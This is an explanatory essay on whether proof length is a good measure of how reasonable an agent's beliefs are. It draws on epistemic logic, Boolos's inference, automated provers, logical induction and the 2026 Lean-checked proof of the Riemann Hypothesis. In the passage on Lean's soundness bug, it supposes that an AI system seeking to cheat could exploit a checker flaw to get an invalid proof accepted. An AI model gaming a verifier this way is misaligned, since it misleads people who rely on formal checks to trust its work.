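3. The agent believes that Jack believes that it is raining. (Consequence rule, from 2)
4. The agent believes that Jack believes that if it is raining, it is cloudy. (Background theory)
5. The agent believes that Jack believes that it is cloudy. (Consequence rule, from 3 and 4)

Measured by number of lines, the umbrella belief is the more reasonable.

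The line count is less reliable than it seems because the consequence rule doesn't limit how much reasoning one application can cover. The agent could skip line 3 of the cloud proof and go straight from lines 2 and 4 to line 5. An agent that believed the axioms of arithmetic could likewise come to believe, in one line, any theorem that follows from them, however hard it was to prove. The number of lines is a guide to difficulty only if we also count the reasoning inside each application of the rule. Counted this way, the umbrella proof has five lines, three about the agent and two about Jack. The cloud proof, without line 3, has eleven: four about the agent, four about Jack and three about the weather.

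Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own program would take a shortcut by replacing "the agent believes that Jack believes it is cloudy" with "it is cloudy", tagged as the agent's view of Jack's view. It would then give the result to an ordinary theorem prover that has no rules for belief. Once the agent has "it is raining" under the right tag, the rest of the cloud proof is an ordinary argument about the weather. The umbrella belief still ranks higher on any of these counts, but in general the length of a proof depends heavily on the formal system.

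### Four candidate costs

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that any of their suggested costs (length, computing time, depth against breadth, or number of different symbols) could work. But these measures can disagree, even about Jack:

| Cost | Umbrella proof | Cloud proof | More reasonable belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, as written above | 3 | 5 | Umbrella |
| Different symbols | 8 | 7 | Cloud |
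| Depth divided by breadth | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | Cloud |

Both proofs use symbols for perceiving, believing, the agent and Jack. The umbrella proof adds lending, the library, umbrellas and visitors, while the cloud proof adds only raining, cloudy and "if". In the last row, depth is the number of inferences in the longest chain and breadth is the number of lines taken from the background theory. The 2017 paper doesn't define the ratio, so this is only one possible definition.

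Length and depth can also rank real proofs differently. Kinyon (2018), in *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving*, used the program Prover9 to prove a theorem in algebra. Its first proof had 470 steps. By feeding each proof back as hints and limiting how many symbols a line could contain, he eventually got one proof with 192 steps and another with 195. The longer proof was shallower, since its longest chain had 29 inferences and the shorter proof's had 33. If these were proofs of two different propositions, an agent that measured length and an agent that measured depth would prefer different propositions.

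Kinyon's experiment also shows how much the length of a known proof depends on the effort spent shortening it. In his experience, the first proof a program finds is never simple. A rival proposition with a 300-step proof would have looked more reasonable than his theorem at the start of the afternoon and less reasonable at the end, although nobody had learned anything new about either. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a language model to shorten proofs and cut one solution to a university competition problem from 1,097 tokens (the units into which they split a proof) to 76. An agent could avoid this problem by always using the shortest possible proof, but it would have to rule out every shorter one to know it had found it, which is rarely feasible.

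Time is the least stable of the four measures. Kinyon doesn't report how long his proofs took to find, because that varies considerably between machines. Time and length can also rank proofs differently. Gu and colleagues found that shorter proofs were often quicker to check, but some were slower.

### Why a longer proof should count against a belief

Both beliefs about Jack follow from the same background theory, so if the theory is true and the rules preserve truth, both beliefs are true. An agent that was certain of the theory and had coherent probabilities would give both a probability of 1. Why, then, should two extra lines of proof make a belief less reasonable?

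One answer is that a longer proof has more steps that could contain a mistake. If each step independently has a 0.01 probability of being wrong, a proof with n steps is sound with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.90 for 10 steps and 0.37 for 100.

A faulty proof can still have a true conclusion, so the agent needs to know how plausible the proposition would be without the proof. If s is the probability that the proof is sound and b is the probability that the proposition is true if the proof is unsound, the proposition has a probability of s + (1 − s)b. When b is one half for both conclusions, the 10-step conclusion has a probability of 0.95 and the 100-step conclusion 0.68. But if b is 0.99 for the 100-step conclusion, its probability rises to 0.99, which is higher than the 10-step conclusion's. On this reading, proof length settles the comparison only when the two propositions would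 be about equally plausible without their proofs. The calculation supplies the missing probabilities, so an agent that can do it should use the probability criterion.

The idea goes back to Hume's *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume argued that people can make mistakes when they apply the infallible rules of mathematics, so our confidence in a result can never be more than a probability. In a merchant's accounts, this probability depends on the bookkeeper's experience and the length of the account. Hume reasoned that if adding two numbers were certain, a long column of such additions would be certain too. Since the column isn't certain, the single addition isn't either. This is consistent with the formula above, because a chain of steps can be unreliable only if some of its steps are.

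Hume went further and argued that we should also doubt our estimate of our own reliability, then doubt that doubt, and so on until no belief is left. This doesn't follow, because the reductions may get smaller. If we take away a quarter of something, then a ninth of what remains, then a sixteenth, and continue forever, half of it is left.

He also noticed that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more still when his friends approve it. Checking can matter as much as length. If a check catches nine mistakes in ten, the error rate per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and a checked 100-step proof is about as reliable as an unchecked 10-step one.

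Machines can check far more thoroughly than that. Gu and colleagues mention a computer-generated solution to a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the informal version. The proof checker Lean verified it, so its length gives little reason to doubt the result, though it makes the proof very hard to follow. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's agent also builds its proofs by formal rules. The argument from error therefore applies much better to a human bookkeeper, or a language model reasoning in ordinary prose, than to their agent.

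Proof length has no effect elsewhere in the system either. Whatever the agent perceives is certain, and the weakest-premise rule gives a conclusion the same level however many steps lead to it. Suppose the agent is also certain that Jack believes rain means clouds. It is then certain of both conclusions about Jack. But a belief is by definition certain only if no other belief is more reasonable, and the umbrella belief is more reasonable than the cloud belief when they are compared by number of lines. The cloud belief is therefore both certain and not certain. The same contradiction arises whenever an agent derives two certain beliefs in different numbers of lines.

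Perhaps the effort needed to prove a belief measures how accessible it is. Hume thought that an argument convinces us less the harder we have to work to follow it, even when we understand it perfectly. This plausibly explains why difficult arguments don't move people, but it doesn't settle whether they should. A better version starts from what an agent can compute. Halpern and Pucella, in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, build on a framework in which an agent explicitly knows the facts that its algorithm works out. An agent with one second to answer may reach the umbrella belief but run out of time before reaching the cloud belief.

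The agent can't compare two beliefs by ease of proof until it has proved both, and by then both are available to it. It could even store them in its background theory as new facts. Each would then have a one-line proof, so they would tie, even though the agent's evidence about Jack hadn't changed. *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning* describes a related trade-off in mathematics. A proof that avoids a powerful lemma (a result proved separately) is usually simpler, because the reader doesn't have to master the lemma's own proof. Citing the lemma usually makes the proof shorter, but only because the lemma's proof isn't counted.

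A third possibility is that an easy proof rests on simpler grounds. The umbrella belief depends on one sentence of the background theory and the cloud belief on two, so the cloud belief depends on more that could be false. If each sentence has a probability of at least 0.95, the umbrella belief has a probability of at least 0.95 and the cloud belief of at least 0.90, by the same bound that Kyburg used for the lottery. This seems the best defence of the criterion, but it supports counting premises, which none of the four candidate measures does. If premises were counted, a long proof from one axiom would be easier than a short proof from ten. Dividing depth by breadth, as in the table, even makes a proof count as easier when it has extra premises. Counting lines can also rank a conjunction above its own parts, if the conjunction is an axiom and each part takes another line to derive, and counting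 premises would avoid this.

### Probabilities for beliefs about beliefs

All of this assumes that the agent has no probability for what Jack believes, but logicians and game theorists have assigned such probabilities for decades.

Suppose rain has a probability of 0.3 and Jack is beside a window with a probability of 0.8, whatever the weather. Beside the window, he can see whether it is raining. Anywhere else, he gives rain a probability of 0.3. An agent that sees rain but can't see Jack should give a probability of 0.8 to "Jack is certain that it is raining" and 0.2 to "Jack gives rain a probability of 0.3". The calculation works because the agent and Jack start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) builds a logic on this assumption, as a special case of a more general logic by Ronald Fagin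 and Joseph Halpern.

Fagin and Halpern's logic doesn't need shared starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* explains that a model in such logics contains a set of possible worlds, each with a probability function for every agent. "Jack gives rain a probability of at least 0.9" is true in some worlds and false in others, just as "it is raining" is, so another agent can give it a probability too. In the encyclopedia's example, two players, a and b, are each sure of their own move. Player b thinks that a has made one move with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4. Player a would give a particular proposition about b a probability of 1/2 after the first move and 1/3 after the other. Player b therefore gives a probability of 1/4 to the claim that a's probability is 1/2.

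Game theorists also need to represent what Ann believes about what Bob believes about what Ann believes, and so on without end. In 1967–68 John Harsanyi found a compact way to do this, called a type space. Each player has a type, which fixes the player's probabilities for the facts and for the other players' types. In the example with the window, Jack has three types. He gives rain a probability of 1 if he sees it through the window, 0 if he sees that it is dry, and 0.3 if he is somewhere else. Since Ann's type gives probabilities to Bob's types, and each of those gives probabilities to Ann's, a small table can generate the whole infinite series. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, singles out how easily the formalism represents beliefs about beliefs as its strength.

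So Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example can't show that nested beliefs lack probabilities in principle, and they claim only that precise numbers are hard to get. They also wanted a language with quantifiers ("everyone", "some ticket") as well as belief operators, and noted that little work existed on uncertainty in such languages. Computation is also difficult. According to *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026), deciding whether a formula is valid in some of Fagin and Halpern's logics is EXPTIME-complete, so the time required can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

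Models of how people understand one another now routinely produce these numbers. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) call probabilistic models the dominant approach to formalising theories of mind. A single Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their probabilistic dependencies, can represent what Alice thinks but not what Alice thinks Bob thinks. Chandra and colleagues' programming language, memo, can represent beliefs about other people's beliefs to any depth.

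In one example, Zoe wonders where Ali works. She assumes that he chooses a bar with probability proportional to exp(quality − distance), so he favours good bars near his workplace. Suppose two bars are equally good. One is at distance 1 from City Hall and 3 from the hospital, and the other is the reverse. If Zoe thinks the two workplaces equally likely and then meets Ali at the bar near City Hall, her probability that he works at City Hall rises to 0.88.

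This number depends on the modeller's choices. Doubling all the distances, which could just mean changing the unit, changes it to 0.98. The modeller also supplies Zoe's initial probabilities and the rule by which Ali chooses. Mistakes are easy to miss. Chandra and colleagues show a natural-looking program, written in an older language, that makes Zoe almost certain to meet Ali even though she doesn't know where he is, and Memo rejects the corresponding program.

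Other systems automate some of these choices. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a model of the person's mind and adjusts it to fit the situation. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely a person's actions are, given certain beliefs and goals. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tests a model on sentences about what someone believes, which is close to Jack's case. Participants watched an agent search a maze for keys hidden in boxes and rated sentences about its beliefs. The model's scores correlated highly with their ratings.

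A maze has a known layout and a known goal, though, and an agent chatting with Jack may have neither. The agent can still get a number from a language model, but it will often have little idea how far to trust that number. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that nobody has yet applied second-order uncertainty to theory of mind, for example by using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Precise numbers are therefore still hard to get in many ordinary cases, but this is a weaker reason for turning to proofs than it was in 2017. A rough probability that Jack noticed the rain may be more useful than the number of lines needed to prove that he did.

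Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had a more general reason to want an alternative. Three years earlier, in *Two Refutations of Hegemonic Bayesianism in Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence* (Bringsjord and Sundar G., 2014; Sundar G. is Govindarajulu), they attacked the views that human cognition consists of Bayesian processing and that such processing is the best route to human-level machines. They pointed out that people prove theorems, and that Bayesian inference cannot prove even Bayes' theorem. They also argued that the formal language underlying the axioms of probability is too weak to express human mathematical reasoning.

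The argument about Bayes' theorem is a good argument against the claim that all thinking is Bayesian, because deriving a theorem is different from updating probabilities on evidence. But many Bayesians claim less. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, complained that critics misdescribe both why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them. The argument about expressive power is closer to the case of Jack, since ordinary probability theory has no symbol for "Jack believes", but Fagin and Halpern's logic adds one and keeps the probabilities. An agent may well need proofs to do mathematics and still do better with probabilities when judging what Jack believes about the weather.

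## Short and long proofs in mathematics: a test of proof length

The agent's two beliefs about Jack had proofs of three and five lines. In mathematics, one proof can be millions of times longer than another, even though both theorems are true if the axioms are. The theorem with the shorter proof is still more reasonable by the proof-length criterion, so mathematics is the hardest test of whether proof length is a good guide to reasonableness.

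### A page in one logic, too long to write in another

First-order logic can generalise about objects ("every number has a successor"). Second-order logic can also generalise about properties of objects ("every property that 1 has..."). In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published a "curious inference" whose premises and conclusion are all first-order, and which is valid in first-order logic, but whose only usable proof is second-order. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, set out its five axioms, which read as follows if we treat the starting object as 1 and the successor of x as x + 1:

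1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
3. f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
4. 1 has the property D.
5. If x has D, then x + 1 has D.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

The first three axioms describe a function f that grows very fast. They make f(1, y) equal to 2y, f(2, y) equal to 2ʸ, and f(3, y) equal to a tower of y twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. The number f(5, 5) is far larger.

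The obvious proof starts with axiom 4 and applies axiom 5 until it reaches f(5, 5), which takes more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Boolos showed that every cut-free first-order proof, meaning one that never establishes a lemma and then uses it, has a length of this order. Eliminating the lemmas from a first-order proof can lengthen it at most to about a tower of twos whose height is proportional to the original length. Since f(5, 5) is a tower of twos too high to write down, a proof with lemmas would be shorter but still too long to write down.

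The second-order proof takes about a page. Call a property inductive if 1 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does, and let N contain whatever has every inductive property. Axioms 4 and 5 make D inductive, so everything in N has D. The rest of the proof shows that f(5, 5) is in N.

Call x "safe" if "f(x, y) is in N" is an inductive property of y. If x is safe, everything in N has this property, so f(x, y) is in N whenever y is. The number 1 is safe, because f(1, 1) is 2 and f(1, y) increases by 2 each time y increases by 1. If x is safe, so is x + 1. Suppose f(x + 1, y) is in N. Then f(x, f(x + 1, y)) is also in N, because x is safe, and by axiom 3 this equals f(x + 1, y + 1). Applying this step four times shows that 5 is safe, so f(5, 5) is in N and has D.

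Kurt Gödel had announced a general result of this kind, without proof, in 1936. It concerns a sequence of systems of arithmetic. The first has quantifiers over numbers, the second adds quantifiers over sets of numbers, the third adds quantifiers over sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function F, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems have a shortest proof of length k in one system and l in the next, where k > F(l). *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) starts from a version that Samuel Buss proved in 1994, and points out that the length of a proof also depends on how one presents the theory.

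A self-referring sentence shows how such gaps arise. Let T be a consistent theory of arithmetic, and consider the sentence "This sentence has no proof in T of length m or less". If it had such a proof, it would be false, and checking the proof would give a proof in T of its negation, so T would be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true. It can be proved in T by checking every candidate proof of length up to m, but every proof of it in T is longer than m.

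A related family of sentences, Con(m), states that T has no proof of a contradiction of length m or less. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) states that writing Con(m) takes about log m symbols, but proving it in T takes at least mᵋ, for some fixed ε above zero. If a stronger theory proves that T is consistent, it can derive Con(m) by substituting m into the general statement, and *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) notes that this takes only about log m symbols. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof of Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski's theorem that adding a single new axiom can shorten proofs by more than any computable function.

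An agent that learns T is consistent gains evidence for every Con(m), so these sentences can reasonably rise in its ranking. Boolos's case is worse for the criterion, because moving to second-order logic gives the agent no new information about f or D, and the conclusion already followed from the axioms. Yet the move raises the conclusion from below any theorem with a thousand-line proof to above it. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* suggests a better use for such comparisons, in judging how useful a theory is. Its example is IΣ₁, a system of arithmetic whose proofs can be super-exponentially shorter than proofs of the same theorems in the weaker system of primitive recursive arithmetic.

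### Whether automated provers find the short proof

Benzmüller and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to five higher-order provers, programs that can reason about properties as well as objects. Each had 300 seconds of processor time. None could solve it without help. The researchers then supplied two definitions, one of "inductive" and one of a property p that holds of x and y when f(x, y) is in N. In other runs they combined both into a single definition, or added an axiom that a property with that definition exists.

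| Help supplied | Prover | Processor time | Inferences | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two definitions | E | 13.8 s | 45 | 16 |
| Two definitions | Zipperposition | 85.7 s | 29 | 6 |
| Two definitions | Leo-III | 231.0 s | 445 | 36 |
| One combined definition | E | 0.3 s | 47 | 17 |
| Existence axiom | E | 0.2 s | 53 | 20 |

Once they had the definitions, the successful provers found the lemmas on their own, including the step from x to x + 1, which Boolos had needed ingenuity to find in 1987.

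The counts are an unreliable measure of how much effort a proof takes. Leo-III's proof has fifteen times as many inferences as Zipperposition's, although both prove the same conclusion from the same axioms. Benzmüller and colleagues say that such comparisons are not meaningful, because provers differ in what counts as one inference. Even within E, replacing the two definitions with the existence axiom cut the time by a factor of about 70 but made the proof eight inferences longer.

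The provers fail without help because their designers worked to eliminate cuts. Eliminating cuts keeps the search manageable, since a prover that may introduce any lemma has endless candidates to try, but it also excludes some short proofs. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) finds that the provers' existing methods for inventing such definitions are generally far too weak.

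An agent that relied on one of these provers would therefore have no proof of Boolos's conclusion until someone gave it a definition, and would then find a proof in under a second. A definition is only an abbreviation and adds no evidence, so it should not make the conclusion more reasonable.

### Why an agent cannot rely on the shortest proof

The length of a proposition's shortest proof would be a steadier measure than the length of whichever proof the agent has, but there is no general way to know how far to search for the shortest one.

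Only finitely many theorems have a given length, so there is an upper bound on the length of their shortest proofs. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) expresses such a bound using the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given size can run before it stops. A program that searches for a proof of φ and stops when it finds one is only slightly longer than φ. If it runs past the Busy Beaver limit for its size, φ has no proof.

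No program can compute this limit, or any other bound on proof length in terms of theorem length, for a theory as strong as arithmetic. If one could, an agent could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every proof up to the bound, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. The same result affects the order of the three criteria, because whether the agent should compare proof lengths or distances depends on whether both propositions are derivable, and for some pairs it will never find out.

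Propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no quantifiers, looks more promising. An agent can decide whether a formula is provable by trying every combination of truth values, but the length of the shortest proof is still hard to estimate. *Rare Speed-up in Automatic Theorem Proving* (2015) cites a 2001 result by Alekhnovich, Buss, Moran and Pitassi that estimating this length within any constant factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 10, or even 1,000. An agent that relies on efficient estimates cannot be sure of correctly ranking two formulas whose shortest proofs have 1,000 and 5,000 steps.

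A less ambitious agent could give both propositions to the same prover, with the same library and time limit, and compare the lengths of the proofs it finds. The resulting ranking is repeatable, but it depends on the prover as much as on the propositions.

The agent could also estimate how long a proof will be before it has one. *LeanProgress* (2025) trains a language model to do this in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model takes the current state of an unfinished proof, and optionally the steps so far, as input and predicts how many steps remain, with an overall accuracy of about 75%. When a prover used these predictions to choose which unfinished proof to extend, it proved 45.2% of a set of test theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, compared with about 41% without them.

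That estimate is useful for a prover, but it is a poor measure of proof length for the criterion. The model was trained on proofs that people had completed, so it estimates how such proofs usually continue, which may be far from the shortest proof. It also produces a number for a false statement, which has no proof if the axioms are true. Once the agent has proved both propositions, as the criterion requires, it can count the steps instead of estimating them.

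Human forecasts of difficulty can also be badly wrong. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

### Probabilities for unproved theorems

A rival approach gives mathematical statements probabilities before anyone proves or refutes them. For example, it is more sensible to give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 7 than to be certain either way. The ordinary rules of probability don't allow this, because an agent that obeys them and is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must already be certain whether the claim is true.

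In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a proposition counts as possible for a person until that person has worked out that it is impossible. Someone who has not yet seen a proof of a theorem can then give it a probability below 1 without being irrational. Haim Gaifman developed a related idea for arithmetic in 2004. His agent obeys the rules of probability only within the limited set of statements it is considering, and only as far as its limited deductive ability allows.

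These proposals limit which probabilities are permissible, but an agent also needs some to start from. One way to assign them is to favour short statements, as in a scheme that Abram Demski published in 2012. A random process draws sentences one at a time, with shorter ones more likely, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. Suppose that φ has 10 symbols, ¬φ has 11, and each extra symbol halves the chance of being drawn. If no other sentence affects whether φ is kept, the process draws φ before ¬φ two times in three, so φ has a probability of 2/3. A notation that made ¬φ shorter than φ would favour ¬φ instead, so the scheme depends on notation just as proof length does, at least until the agent has done some deduction.

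Scott Garrabrant and colleagues took a different route in *Logical Induction* (2016). They don't prescribe the starting probabilities. Instead they require that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against the agent over time. The definition has several parts:

1. A deductive process proves theorems and publishes a growing list of them, day by day.
2. Each day the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so its price acts as a probability.
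3. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at these prices. Only strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time count.
4. A trader's holdings are worth different amounts depending on which sentences are true. The definition considers every assignment of "true" and "false" that respects "and", "or" and "not" and fits the theorems published so far. If the process has proved that φ and ψ are not both true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total.
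5. A trader exploits the agent if, across all these assignments and all days, its possible losses never pass some fixed amount but its possible winnings grow without limit.
6. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

The digits of π show how this constrains the prices. Suppose the agent keeps charging $0.05 for "the nth digit is 7" as n grows. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader that buys a share each time will earn about $1 for every $0.50 it spends. To avoid this, the agent must raise its price towards $0.10. If some efficient method could predict the digits better, a trader could use it, and the agent would have to learn that pattern too.

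Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion. For any one trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. Their algorithm combines the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

A logical inductor's price for a sentence converges to 1 if the sentence is provable, to 0 if it is refutable, and to a value strictly in between if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simple market that pays out only on proofs, where both a sentence that everyone knew to be undecidable and its negation would have a price of 0. A logical inductor's prices for the two must add up to 1 in the limit.

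If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the agent's price for the nth theorem on day n is guaranteed to approach 1 as n grows, even when the proofs grow much too fast for the deductive process to keep up. For example, the agent learns to trust the sentences Con(m), which say that its axioms have no contradiction of length m or less, even when m grows as fast as any given computable function. The proof-length criterion would rank these sentences lower and lower as m grows.

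However, the guarantees concern the long run and don't limit how wrong the agent can be today. The algorithm is also much too slow to use, partly because it has to consider the possible combinations of truth values for the sentences that traders hold. Fifty unrelated sentences have more than 10¹⁵ such combinations. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, therefore calls it a partial solution. The 2024 paper proposes an alternative market, in which people bet on a game between one player who tries to verify a statement and another who tries to falsify it, but this isn't a fast version of logical induction.

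In principle, the proof-length criterion is unnecessary for mathematics. Logical induction shows that a computable agent can have a probability for every sentence in its language, so it could always compare sentences by probability. Two theorems that it had proved and checked would both have probabilities close to 1. In practice, an agent today would have to get its probabilities from something much cruder, such as a language model, with the inconsistencies already described. But even a crude probability estimates whether a statement is true, which is the right thing to estimate. An agent that has two proofs and no probabilities could reasonably treat the two theorems as equal.

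### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. If errors occurred independently at an average rate of one per million lines, the probability that an unchecked proof of that length had no errors would be e⁻¹⁷, or about 4 in 100 million.

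A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the exported proof took up 61.6 gigabytes. One checker, nanoda, checked it in under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

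On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. The new version passed all of Rubinstein's checks. The length had fallen by a factor of more than 200 in five days, but the Riemann Hypothesis was no better established than on 21 November.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines. An agent that judged reasonableness by counting lines of proof would have found Fermat's Last Theorem more reasonable than the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, but by the 25th it would have found the Riemann Hypothesis far more reasonable.

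*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that deleting unused code could have removed only about 8% of the first version, so that version did not contain 16.9 million lines of waste. The final argument took up 6.6%, and the rest built the tools it needed, many of them missing from Mathlib. If Mathlib had already contained those tools, the same argument would have counted as about one-fifteenth as long.

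Length could still matter if the checkers were unreliable. Xena notes that Lean had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof. A longer proof has more chances to hit such a bug by accident, but an AI system looking for a way to cheat would need to exploit it only once, and could do so in a short proof. An agent worried about this should run a second checker with different code, which took minutes for the Riemann Hypothesis.

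A more likely mistake is that the code proves something other than people think. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert will spot this at once, but some statements depend on far more code. In October and November, one proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The AI company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and its statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most exotic groups.

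For a checked proof, then, the length of the definitions a person still has to read is a better guide to the remaining risk than the length of the proof. The Riemann Hypothesis does very well by this measure, since its statement uses only Mathlib's vetted definitions. The measure isn't perfect either. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's definitions are correct is that the theorem could be proved from them, presumably because a mistake in one of the groups would probably have made the classification false. A successful proof is evidence only against mistakes that make a theorem false, so it would not reveal one that made the theorem trivial.

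Whether anyone has checked a proof matters more than either length. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that needed repairs within days. According to Xena, the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code and shared a sign error. But in about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, the main Lean result was one of the paper's corollaries, so an agent that counted the lines of that code would have measured the proof of a different proposition.

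Shorter proofs may still be worth having because people want to understand proofs. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks established the result without explaining it. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide to the original proof, written with the help of AI models, still left thirteen hypotheses without a full proof on paper. But the number of lines is a poor measure even of how easy a proof is to understand. Sernau and colleagues released their proof in two editions, and the one for human readers, at about 300,000 lines, is four times as long as the compact one.

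## Who owned the gun: comparing propositions that cannot be derived

A detective with two suspects may have no proof against either. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that agents may be in this position more often than they have probabilities or proofs for both propositions, and they illustrate it with a small murder mystery. Their agent is certain of three things:

- Either Alice or Bob is the murderer.
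- Whoever owned the gun at the time of the murder, t₃, is the murderer.
- Alice owned the gun at an earlier time, t₀.

The agent cannot derive that Alice did it, because she may have parted with the gun before t₃, and it cannot derive that Bob did it either, so the derivability criterion applies. The agent can prove Alice's guilt by assuming only that she kept the gun, but to prove Bob's it has to assume that some event, such as a sale, gave him the gun. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that the agent has some presumption (level 2) that Alice did it.

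### Facts that persist

Whether the agent can prove that Alice kept the gun depends on how it reasons about time. The 2017 system extends the event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986. With it, an agent can work out what is true at a given time from a list of events and a description of what those events change. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, gives a simple version with three axioms. They concern fluents, which are facts that can change, such as who owns a gun:

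1. A fluent holds at a time if it held at the start and nothing has ended it since.
2. A fluent also holds at a time if an earlier event started it and nothing has ended it since.
3. Something ended a fluent between two times exactly when an event that ends it happened between them.

By the first axiom, Alice owned the gun at t₃ if nothing had ended her ownership. But the agent has no proof that nothing did. Its background theory doesn't mention a sale, but it doesn't rule one out either.

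This is an instance of the frame problem, the difficulty of describing what actions change without also listing everything they don't change. In Shanahan's example, which also involves a gun, somebody loads the gun, sneezes and then shoots. The agent can't derive the victim's death from the axioms, because nobody has told it that sneezing doesn't unload a gun.

The usual remedy is to assume that facts persist until something changes them. Shanahan does this with circumscription, a technique that restricts a relation to as few cases as the theory allows. Circumscribing "happens" and the effects of events leaves only the events and effects that the theory implies. An agent that reasons this way can derive that Alice still owned the gun at t₃, and therefore that she is the murderer. The computer system in *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*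 (2026) already does such reasoning. It can derive that a light is on between times 10 and 20 and return the full proof.

"Alice did it" is therefore underivable only because the 2017 agent treats the assumption of persistence as a change to its theory instead of starting with it.

### The distance to each suspect

The agent may add a set of statements Θ to its background theory Γ and remove a set Λ, provided that the new theory is consistent. A measure π gives the size of the change. The distance δ(Γ, φ) is the size of the smallest change that lets the agent prove φ.

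The printed formula for δ requires the new theory to prove ψ where it should require φ, so φ has no effect on its own distance. The preceding formula, for choosing Θ and Λ, correctly uses φ. The paper also calls π a similarity function, but π has to measure difference because the agent looks for the lowest score.

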